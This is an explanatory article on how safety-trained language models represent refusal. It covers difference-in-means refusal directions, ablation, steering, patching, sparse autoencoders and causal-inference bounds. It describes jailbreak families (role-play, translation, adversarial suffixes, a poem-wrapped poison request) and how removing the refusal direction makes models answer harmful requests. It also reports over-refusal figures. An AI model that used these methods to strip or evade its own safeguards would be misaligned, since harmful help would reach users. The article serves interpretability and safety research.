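# Average and Per-Prompt Explanations of Refusal in Safety-Trained Language Models

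## Refusal, jailbreaks and how a model's internal activity is tested

A large language model continues text one small piece at a time. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to answer requests. As part of this training, they fine-tune the model for safety, adjusting its weights using chosen examples or ratings of its answers, so that it declines requests for help with a weapon or a fraud but still answers ordinary ones. These refusals usually open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Safety training can also cause over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a stalled computer process.

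A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it refuses when asked plainly. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) lists methods including role-play, encoding or translating the request, and adversarial suffixes, which are strings that a search program finds and the attacker appends to the request. Other attackers spread the request over several turns or break it into pieces. Jailbreaks built by the same method form an attack family.

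Anyone can download an open-weight model and record its internal activity, the numbers it computes between prompt and answer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction in this activity controls refusal in each of 13 such models. They computed each direction by averaging over many prompts. A common explanation of jailbreaks is that they suppress activity along this direction. It is harder to tell whether this explains why a particular jailbreak worked, and the evidence comes from a fairly small set of measurements and interventions.

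### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The models that Arditi and colleagues studied have 18 to 80 layers.

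Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector and leave the rest of it in place. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

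The residual stream is a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text, and runs again.

The subscript $1{:}i$ in the formula means that a token's activation can depend on that token and earlier ones, but not on later ones. This matters for the study of refusal because only the positions at the end of a prompt can reflect the whole request. In a chat model, the software wraps each request in a chat template, a fixed frame of markers, so the prompt ends with markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. These chat-template tokens are the same for every prompt, but their activations differ because attention carries information about the request into them. The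 model also predicts the first token of its answer at the last of these tokens.

Arditi and colleagues looked for their refusal direction only at these positions, and in nine of the 13 models the best candidate came from the last one. The choice of position changes what a researcher measures. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the request with the last token of the template, using harmful and harmless requests that the models had accepted or refused. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it, while at the end of the template they grouped by refusal. In cases of over-refusal, harmless requests that the model refused therefore grouped with other harmless requests at the first position and with other refused requests at the second.

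### Directions, projections and cosine similarity

Much of this research assumes that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. This assumption has had a lot of success, but *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) points to exceptions, such as concepts that two language models represent in a circle.

A direction is a vector that matters only for where it points, so researchers scale it to length one and write it $\hat{r}$. The projection of an activation $x$ onto it is the number $\hat{r}^{\mathsf T}x$, which measures how far $x$ extends that way. Cosine similarity divides the projection by the length of $x$:

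$$\cos(x,\hat{r}) = \frac{\hat{r}^{\mathsf T}x}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite).

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Let $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$ and $x = (3, 4)$. The length of $x$ is 5, its projection onto $\hat{r}$ is 3 and its cosine similarity with $\hat{r}$ is 0.6. Suppose a different prompt gives $x = (3, 10)$. The projection is still 3, but the cosine similarity drops to about 0.29 because the activation is larger in the other direction. A fall in cosine similarity between a refused request and its jailbroken version can therefore mean that the jailbreak removed some of the refusal signal, or that it greatly increased the activation in other directions.

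### Three interventions

Activation addition, or steering, adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model processes a prompt:

$$x' = x + r.$$

Adding $r = (2, 0)$ to the activation $(3, 4)$ gives $(5, 4)$. Adding the vector tests whether more of this component is enough to produce the behaviour. When Arditi and colleagues added their vector at every token in one layer of Gemma 7B and asked for three benefits of yoga, the model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. A vector that is too small may change nothing, and Kumar and Ahuja warn that one that is too large can make the model produce nonsense.

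Directional ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along a direction:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\mathsf T}x.$$

Here $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$. This tests whether the model needs the component to refuse. Arditi and colleagues ablate the component at every layer and every token, because otherwise a later layer could write it back in.

Activation patching replaces an activation from one prompt with the activation recorded on another, and asks whether the difference between the two prompts that matters for the answer passes through that spot. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with a pair of short prompts. The researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with one of its activations overwritten by the saved one, and checks whether the prediction moves from "Rome"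 towards "Paris". Repeating this across layers and components shows where the model handles the landmark. In symbols, a full patch sets

$$x' = x_{\text{source}}.$$

A narrower version, which Kumar and Ahuja use, swaps only the part along one direction $\hat{v}$:

$$x' = x - \hat{v}\hat{v}^{\mathsf T}x + \hat{v}\hat{v}^{\mathsf T}x_{\text{source}}.$$

If the source activation is $(-1, 2)$, a full patch turns $(3, 4)$ into $(-1, 2)$, while a patch along $(1, 0)$ gives $(-1, 4)$.

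For jailbreaks, the natural prompts to compare are the plain request, which the model refuses, and the jailbreak, which it answers. Patching an activation from the plain request into the jailbreak tests whether it is sufficient to restore refusal, and patching the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. Suppose a model refuses only when components A and B are both active, and the jailbreak has switched both off. Restoring A alone does nothing, yet breaking A alone in the plain request ends the refusal. If either component were enough by itself, restoring A would bring back the refusal, and breaking A would not end it. A patch that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

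Patching also misses any component that behaves identically on the two prompts, however much the answer depends on it. Jailbreaks are harder to patch in practice because a long role-play prompt and a one-line request do not match token for token, so the researcher has to decide which activation replaces which.

### Reading activity and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict some property of the prompt, such as whether the request is harmful. It does not change the activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present in them, but this is only a correlation. Harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary, so a probe may detect those differences while the model bases its decision on something else. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic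 Interpretability in NLP* that a useful predictor need not correspond to anything the model uses.

An intervention gives causal evidence because the researcher controls the only thing that changes. In a paired run, the same model processes the same prompt twice, once with the intervention and once without. If it always picks the most probable next token, chance plays no part, and any difference between the two answers comes from the edit. (For a single prompt, that difference is what statisticians call an individual effect.)

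Even when an edit changes a model's output, it may not show how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample in which a direction combines one part that tracks the concept but has no connection to the output with another that can influence the output but is normally inactive. Patching along the direction passes a signal from the first part to the second, so the answer changes through a route the model was not using. Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because some models have backup components that become active when a researcher disables the main one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

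Zero is not a neutral value for an activation, so ablating activity to zero can also put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching, partly because the replacement values at least come from a real prompt.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe, or an average over two sets of prompts, yields a direction for a concept that the researcher chose beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way to find directions without choosing the concepts first. It is a small network, separate from the language model, that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions out of a very large stock. In the form that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives,

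$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first step, the encoder, computes a strength for each direction, with $\sigma$ a function that can set weak ones to zero. The second step rebuilds the activation from the directions, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and far outnumber the activation's dimensions. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the number of active directions low, in the hope that each will stand for one recognisable thing. Researchers work out what a direction stands for mainly by reading the texts on which it is most active. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label based only on hand-picked examples as weak evidence. They also caution that a concept may be present even when its direction has zero strength, since a more specialised direction may have absorbed it.

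The rebuilt activation never quite matches the original, and the difference, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues found that larger autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same passages as smaller ones, and part of the error may remain at any size. The decomposition is therefore less complete for some texts than for others, which is a problem when explaining a single prompt.

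The error can also contaminate an experiment. A researcher who edits the strengths from $f$ to $f'$ and feeds the rebuilt activation back into the model has made two changes, the intended edit and the loss of $e$. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the remedy, which is to keep the error and add only the change:

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(f' - f).$$

### Scoring refusal

All of these experiments need a rule for deciding whether the model refused. The rule that takes the least work is a list of set phrases. Arditi and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if any of 12 phrases, such as "I apologize" or "As an AI", occurs anywhere in it. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applies a similar list of 30 phrases to about 215,000 answers, which would take a lot of work to score any other way. The rule fails when an answer contains an apology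 followed by the requested help. In one example from Arditi and colleagues, the phrase list scores an answer from Qwen 72B as a refusal because it includes a statement that the model cannot help with breaking into a chemical facility, even though the answer then immediately outlines the steps.

A second option is a classifier, usually another language model, that judges whether the answer is harmful. It can catch the Qwen case, but it also makes mistakes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested the classifier from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests, on answers that people had labelled. It missed 12% of the harmful answers. When the researchers had the same answers rewritten as stories, it missed 36%, although the human labels stayed the same. A role-play jailbreak that produces a harmful story could therefore be wrongly counted as a failure.

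Classifiers also err the other way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with human labels on the output of jailbreak attacks and found them only slightly better than chance on average. That figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that another classifier had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. The paper's warning about particular attacks is sounder, because an attack that tries thousands of variants and keeps the one the classifier rates most harmful will pick up the classifier's mistakes along with any real successes. Using several classifiers helps only in part. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that their verdicts correlate moderately and differ on a substantial fraction of answers.

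The third method looks only at the first output token. Each model tends to begin its refusals in one or two ways, often with "I", so Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of those opening tokens to get $P_{\text{refusal}}$ and take the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}.$$

The score is above zero when a refusal is more likely than not. Computing it does not require the model to write an answer, so testing thousands of interventions is practical. The score is unreliable when a compliant answer starts like a refusal. Kumar and Ahuja describe a jailbreak that hides a request about household poisons between two poems and tells the model to begin with "I. Sonnet". The answer starts with "I", just as "I cannot" does, and the harmful part comes later.

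Kumar and Ahuja compared successful jailbreaks with the refusals that the same requests drew when asked plainly. The two answers began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 pairs for a Llama model and in 82 of 1,504 for a Gemma model. This overlap was rare for most attack families but very common for a few, so a first-token score that looks accurate overall can be wrong about most of the jailbreaks in one family.

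## What the single refusal direction averages over

The claim that one direction controls refusal rests on a short recipe. For each of their 13 open-weight chat models, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the activations at the chat-template tokens after each one. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and similar collections, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. At every layer $l$ and position $i$, they subtracted the mean harmless activation from the mean harmful one:

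$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t).$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation on prompt $t$. This difference-in-means method gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. The researchers tested the candidates on a separate validation set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, and kept the best one as the model's refusal direction.

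They then tested it on 100 new requests of each kind. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and rarely refused the harmless ones. Ablating the direction largely ended the refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. The same recipe worked on models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights, which is good evidence that the direction plays a large part in refusal. But the recipe averages over prompts at three points, and each average can hide differences between prompts.

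### Three averages

The direction itself is a mean. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, writes it as the average of one vector per harmful prompt:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(x_j - \mu_{\text{harmless}}\big),$$

where $x_j$ is the activation on harmful prompt $j$ and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ is the mean harmless activation. The individual vectors can point in quite different directions. If half of the prompts move the activation by +1 along some axis and the other half move it by −1, the mean shows no movement along that axis, however much it matters for each refusal.

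Arditi and colleagues also chose between candidate directions by their mean effect. They ablated each one, computed the log-odds that the model would open with a refusal on each of the 32 harmful validation requests, and looked for the lowest average. The selected directions had averages from about −4 to −14, depending on the model. Suppose ablating a direction lowers the log-odds to −12 on 16 requests and leaves them at +2 on the other 16. The average is −5, close to the selected direction's score for Llama-2 7B, but the model would probably still refuse half of the requests. A direction that worked perfectly on a small group of prompts and did nothing on the rest would not be selected.

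To be selected, a candidate direction also had to produce average refusal log-odds above zero when added to harmless requests. The average was 0.126 for Llama-3 70B, compared with 7.681 for Llama-3 8B. An average that close to zero could mean that the model was about equally likely to refuse or answer most requests, or that it was very likely to refuse some and very likely to answer others.

Finally, the reported success is a rate over test requests. The models refused nearly all of the harmful requests before ablation, so this rate is close to the fraction of requests on which ablation changed the answer, but it does not identify those requests. Two directions could each succeed on 80 out of 100 requests and fail on different sets of 20, and the failures might share a topic or phrasing.

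All three averages also leave out jailbreaks. The harmful requests were plain, and the researchers filtered out validation and test requests that the model was already likely to answer. The resulting direction describes how a model refuses direct requests.

### How the mix of prompts shapes the direction

Changing the mix of prompts can change the mean difference substantially, even if the model stays the same. Suppose harmful requests come in two groups, fraud and weapons. Compared with harmless requests, fraud requests move the activation by $(1, 0)$ and weapons requests move it by $(0, 1)$. With equal numbers of each, the mean difference is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each group's own vector. If 90% of the requests are about fraud, the mean difference becomes $(0.9, 0.1)$, and its cosine similarity is 0.99 with the fraud vector and 0.11 with the weapons vector.

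The effect of ablation also depends on the mix of prompts. Ablating the equal-mix direction removes half of each group's shift. Ablating the 90/10 direction removes about 99% of the fraud shift but only about 1% of the weapons shift, so a weapons request would look almost untouched. A researcher might then conclude that weapons requests do not depend on "the refusal direction", when they depend on a direction that is barely represented in the dataset.

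Labunets measures how concentrated the per-prompt vectors are in a real model, using a quantity called stable rank. If $M$ is the matrix with one of these vectors in each row, its stable rank is

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2},$$

the total squared length of the rows divided by the largest amount that lies along any single direction. It equals 1 when all the vectors lie on one line. In a version of the OLMo 2 model with one billion weights, it came out at around 1 to 3 across several datasets. This is evidence of real concentration, but a low value can still hide a minority. In the fraud and weapons example, the stable rank is 2 for the equal mix and only 1.11 for the 90/10 mix, even though the weapons vectors are still at right angles to the fraud vectors.

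The concentration may arise because most refusals in the training data begin with the same words, so training pushes the activations for many different requests the same way. Labunets tested this by fine-tuning the model to refuse ordinary chemistry questions, using between one and 16 different opening words. At similar refusal rates, more varied openings raised the stable rank and made single-direction ablation less effective. The averaged account may therefore fit some models better than others because of how their developers wrote the training refusals.

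The direction can be quite stable when the prompts are of the same general kind. *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computed it for one Llama model from five separate sets of prompts. The average cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.94, and the lowest for any pair was 0.89. But directions from different kinds of refusal can differ in their effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions from 11 kinds, including refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Ablating a direction from one kind ended between 0% and 73.5% of the refusals in a shared test set, depending on the kind and the model. Ablating a direction from a mixture of all 11 ended between 69.5% and 87.1%. Averaging over more kinds of refusal gave a direction that worked better in general, but this doesn't show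 that it correctly describes any one refusal.

The harmless prompts also matter, since the direction is a difference between two sets. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when the two sets come from separate sources, other differences between them can leak into the vector. It instead builds pairs from a shared template, changing only the phrase that should trigger a refusal. Arditi and colleagues did not match their AdvBench and Alpaca requests in this way.

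A prompt's language can also put it outside the average. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, translated harmful requests into 17 other languages and compared their activations with a refusal direction computed in English. Llama-3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of the requests in widely used languages, but over 70% in languages with less training data. Requests in these languages produced activations that projected too weakly onto the English direction, and the researchers conclude that the refusal mechanism was intact but never triggered. The English direction may also be a poor measure of refusal in Yoruba or Zulu.

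### The same ablation under different system prompts

The text around a request can matter as much as the request itself. Chat software often places a system prompt, which contains general instructions, before the user's request. Llama-2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B and tested the modified model on 159 HarmBench requests. The model gave harmful answers to 22.6% of them with the default system prompt and to 79.9% without it.

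Those rates correspond to 36 and 127 requests. Both runs used the same requests, and the model always picked its most probable next token, so the result of the ablation depended on the system prompt for at least 91 of the 159 requests. The largest Llama-2 model showed a similar gap, with rates of 4.4% and 62.9%.

The wording of the instructions does not fully explain this. When the researchers gave Llama-2's system prompt to a Qwen 7B model with its own refusal direction removed, the rate of harmful answers fell only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Across 12 different system prompts, the rate averaged 30.0% for Llama-2 7B (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% for Qwen 7B (standard deviation 5.9 points). A single figure for how well ablation works is therefore reasonable for Qwen 7B, but for Llama-2 7B it means little without the system prompt used.

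### One adversarial suffix

Arditi and colleagues have much less evidence about jailbreaks than about plain requests. They studied one adversarial suffix on one model, Qwen 1.8B. A search program had generated 100 suffixes, each for a particular harmful request, and the researchers picked one that also worked on many others. They ran the model on 128 harmful requests that it refused, giving it each request alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix controls for the effect of adding text.

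When random text was added to a harmful request, the last token's cosine similarity with the refusal direction stayed high, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests. The suffix also affected the eight attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) that contribute most to the refusal direction. They contributed much less, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix. Their smaller contribution makes it less likely that the cosine similarity fell only because activity grew in other directions.

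The evidence fits the suffix suppressing refusal but does not prove it. The researchers did not restore the lost activity to see whether refusal came back. They also chose the suffix because it worked on many prompts, which makes it more likely than other suffixes to act through something those prompts share. A suffix that works on only one request could act differently, and the experiment did not test role-play, translation or any other kind of attack.

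Huang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity with a refusal direction for 200 prompts of each type in Llama-3.1 8B. The average was 0.37 for plain harmful requests, 0.23 for requests with jailbreak framing and −0.38 for harmless requests, so a typical jailbreak prompt was much closer to the harmful requests than to the harmless ones. Similarity varied more among jailbreak prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.06 for plain harmful requests. The figures combine successful and failed jailbreaks, so it is unclear from them whether the successful ones had the lowest values.

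### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". As a claim about a population, this means that removing the direction would end most refusals of plain harmful requests like those in the test set, and adding it would make the model refuse most everyday instructions. With 100 test requests, an observed rate of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points.

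The share of refusals that ablation ends gives only a probability for any one prompt. If ablation ends 80% of refusals, a refused request picked at random from the same population has an 80% chance of being one of them. A request with an unusual topic, language or system prompt may have a very different chance. Running the model on that request with and without ablation can show whether ablation ends the refusal. If the model refuses normally and answers under ablation, the direction was necessary for that refusal, given everything else in the prompt and the model.

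Even this does not explain why a jailbreak worked. A model may need activity along the refusal direction to refuse, and still answer a jailbreak while that activity is present, for example because the jailbreak interferes with a later step.

The explanation that jailbreaks suppress the direction depends more on the claim of sufficiency. If strong activity along the direction always led to refusal, any jailbreak that got an answer must have weakened that activity. But Arditi and colleagues tested sufficiency on everyday harmless instructions, which contain nothing designed to prevent a refusal. Applying the claim to jailbreaks requires showing that the same activity still produces refusal when the jailbreak text is present.

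What the direction represents is also not entirely certain. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction because of what it does, but acknowledge that it could represent something like "harm" or "danger". They present their work as proof that such a direction exists and leave the best way of finding it to later research.

### From one direction to a cone

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal involves more than one direction. They begin with a random vector and adjust it step by step until it has the effects they want. Ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. The training minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

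$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{abl}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}.$$

They then train several vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ together, keeping them at right angles to one another. The aim is for every positive combination of these vectors to control refusal as well. The combinations form what the researchers call a concept cone:

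$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lambda_k b_k : \lambda_k \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

In two dimensions, the cone generated by the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ is the quarter of the plane between them. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension increased, especially in smaller models.

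A cone is different from the fraud and weapons example, where each group of requests has its own direction. If every direction in a cone ends refusal for many of the same prompts, the directions may be several ways to disrupt one mechanism. This could be true even of directions at right angles, since Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one direction also reduced activity in later layers along another at right angles to it.

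They therefore looked for directions where ablating one has almost no effect on the others, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together prevented more refusals, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. This is stronger evidence that refusal has separable parts.

In another experiment on differences between prompts, the researchers sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the one that worked best for each prompt. For comparison, they used a single direction, randomly sampled the same number of answers from the model, and again kept the best. With a few attempts, the varied directions did better, so some prompts probably respond to directions other than the best general-purpose one. With many attempts, random variation in the answers mattered more than the choice of direction.

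Later work disagrees on how many directions are needed. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one direction was enough to control refusal of harmful requests in two models, and that several different directions worked about equally well. But when the model was instructed to refuse everything, even five dimensions could not reliably control its refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly reports that variation in over-refusal takes more dimensions to capture than variation in refusal of harmful requests.

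*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, with their predecessors and finds that refusal has not become uniformly harder to ablate. It also notes that even when refusal occupies several dimensions, a researcher may not have to remove all of them.

### Whether several directions solve the problem

Using several directions helps. In the fraud and weapons example, ablating both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ removes the whole shift for both groups, whatever the mix. But finding both directions is difficult. A method that keeps only the direction with the most activity in the 90/10 dataset would keep the fraud direction and drop the weapons direction. If the dataset contained no weapons requests, no method could learn their direction from it.

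Wollschläger and colleagues don't average activations, but they still train their directions to minimize an error averaged over prompts. If a group of prompts makes up 1% of the data, failing on all of them adds little to that error. They also trained every direction towards the same target answers, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have made it harder to find fully distinct mechanisms.

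Averages also affect how researchers decide when they have enough directions. Wang and colleagues stop counting dimensions once the success rate levels off. They used 50 requests in each test, so an extra direction that mattered for only one of them would raise the rate by about two percentage points. On a graph, this increase would look like no improvement, even though the direction was essential for that request.

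A larger set of directions also doesn't show which one matters for a particular prompt, because ablating them all together may end a refusal without identifying the direction responsible. Choosing the best direction for each prompt comes closer to an individual explanation, but Wollschläger and colleagues made that choice after seeing the answers. To predict the right direction for a new prompt, they would need to know which features of a prompt make one direction work better than another.

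## Individual, conditional and average causal effects

A clinical trial can show that a drug helps patients on average without showing what it did for any one of them. Similarly, averaged explanations of refusal don't show what caused a model to refuse any one prompt. Statisticians describe this gap using potential outcomes, a framework they usually credit to Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives a widely used account of the framework.

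### Potential outcomes

The framework starts with a population of units, which can be patients, plots of land or, in this case, prompts. Each unit $u$ has two potential outcomes. $Y_u(1)$ is the outcome if the unit receives a treatment, and $Y_u(0)$ is the outcome if it does not. Suppose the treatment is an intervention such as activation addition, and the outcome is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. The individual effect is the difference for one prompt,

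$$\tau_u = Y_u(1) - Y_u(0),$$

and the average effect is the mean of these differences over the population. The conditional average effect is the mean among prompts that share some features $x$, such as a language or an attack family:

$$\tau(x) = E\big[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,\big].$$

Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. An adversarial suffix can have one individual effect on a prompt relative to no suffix and another relative to a random suffix, so anyone reporting "the effect of the suffix" has to specify the alternative.

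A patient receives only one of the two treatments, so only one of the two outcomes can be observed. In an example from *Problem of causal inference*, a patient called Joyce would live another four years with the standard treatment but only one year after a new surgery. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors see her live four years but never learn that she would have lived only one after the surgery. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

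He describes two ways around it. The statistical solution estimates the average effect instead of individual effects. The mean of the differences equals the difference between the means, so researchers can estimate the average outcome with treatment from some units and the average without it from others. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable.

The scientific solution is to expose the same unit to both conditions in turn and argue that nothing else has changed. Holland's example is a light switch. Most people would accept that flicking it shows what it does, because the light's response does not depend on the time of day and being off beforehand does not alter the wiring. The test would be much less convincing if the light had been flickering by itself.

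Holland warns that, for a particular unit, the average effect "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it" when effects vary widely. For refusal, the effect on a single prompt must be −1, 0 or +1, so any other average, such as +0.5, shows that effects vary across prompts and cannot be the effect on any one of them.

### Four ways a prompt can respond

With two possible outcomes in each of two conditions, there are four types of prompt:

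| Response type | Without intervention | With intervention | Individual effect | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | refusal | refusal | 0 | $\pi_{11}$ |
| Never refuses | answer | answer | 0 | $\pi_{00}$ |
| Moved to refusal | answer | refusal | +1 | $\pi_{01}$ |
| Moved to compliance | refusal | answer | −1 | $\pi_{10}$ |

Let $p_0$ be the refusal rate without the intervention and $p_1$ the rate with it. Then

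$$p_0 = \pi_{10} + \pi_{11}, \qquad p_1 = \pi_{01} + \pi_{11}, \qquad p_1 - p_0 = \pi_{01} - \pi_{10}.$$

The share of prompts that always refuse cancels out of the last equation, so the average effect determines only the difference between the share moved to refusal and the share moved to compliance. An average of zero could mean that the intervention had no effect on any prompt, or that it moved half of the prompts to refusal and the other half to compliance.

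*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem by counting equations. Only three equations constrain the four unknown shares: one for each of the two refusal rates and one requiring the shares to add up to 1. Testing more prompts gives more precise estimates of the two rates but does not add a fourth equation.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that the two rates determine the share harmed only if, among units with the same features, the outcome never varies in at least one of the two conditions. The ablation tests by Arditi and colleagues come close to this, because the models already refused nearly all of the harmful requests, so ablation could move very few of them to refusal. Activation addition on a mixed set of jailbreaks does not start from such a uniform outcome, because some of the jailbreaks already fail.

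### Bounds on the share moved the wrong way

Although the two rates do not determine the share moved to compliance, they do limit it:

$$\max(p_0 - p_1,\, 0) \;\le\; \pi_{10} \;\le\; \min(p_0,\, 1 - p_1).$$

Suppose a defence raises the refusal rate on a set of jailbreaks from 30% to 80%, an average effect of +50 percentage points. A prompt that moved from refusal to compliance must be among the 30% that the model refused before and also among the 20% that it answers afterwards. The share can therefore be at most 20%. It can also be zero, since prompts moved to refusal could account for the entire change. These three populations all produce the same two rates:

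| Moved to compliance | Moved to refusal | Always refuses | Never refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 6% | 56% | 24% | 14% |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 0% |

The defence in the last row causes a harmful answer to one prompt in five that the model would otherwise have refused. Kallus shows that the bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between the bounds is consistent with the two rates, so no analysis of the same rates could narrow the range.

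Wu and colleagues note that the extremes require unusual populations. In this example, reaching 20% requires a defence that works on every jailbreak that previously succeeded. They narrow the range by making an assumption about the correlation $\rho$ between the two potential outcomes, which gives

$$\pi_{10} = p_0(1-p_1) - \rho\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)\,p_1(1-p_1)}.$$

With the rates above, the share of prompts that moved to compliance is about $0.06 - 0.18\rho$. If the correlation $\rho$ is zero or positive, this share is at most 6%. If $\rho$ is no higher than 0.2, the share is at least 2%, even though the average effect is strongly positive.

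Wu and colleagues consider a positive correlation a mild assumption in medicine, because a patient's general health affects the outcome under either treatment. The correlation may also be positive for prompts, because a model is more likely to refuse a bluntly worded request with or without the defence. But it could be negative if too large an added vector produces nonsense mainly on prompts that were already close to refusal, and the scoring rule does not count nonsense as refusal.

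Grouping prompts by their features can also narrow the range, as Kallus shows, because the bounds apply within each group. Suppose the jailbreaks come from two equally large families. The defence raises refusal from 0% to 70% in one and from 60% to 90% in the other, so the overall rates are still 30% and 80%. In the first family, no prompt was refused before the defence, so none can have switched from refusal to compliance. In the second, at most 10% can have switched, because only 10% get compliance afterwards. The upper bound for the whole set therefore falls from 20% to 5%.

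Grouping can also reveal harm that is not visible in the overall rates. Suppose instead that refusal rises from 20% to 90% in a family with 80% of the prompts and falls from 70% to 40% in a family with the other 20%. The overall rates are again 30% and 80%, but now at least 30% of the prompts in the smaller family, or 6% of all prompts, must have moved from refusal to compliance.

The same arithmetic applies to Llama-2 7B with its refusal direction removed, where the system prompt changed the result for at least 91 of 159 requests. The number could be as high as 155 if all 32 requests that drew no harmful answer without the system prompt drew one with it.

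### Why a conditional average is still an average

Adding features makes the groups narrower, but a group's average effect describes each individual in it only if the features determine the effect. Wu and colleagues give an example with two groups of patients. In the first, a drug helps 80% of patients and harms 20%. In the second, it helps 60% and does nothing for the rest. The conditional average effect is 0.6 in both groups, but the drug harms patients only in the first.

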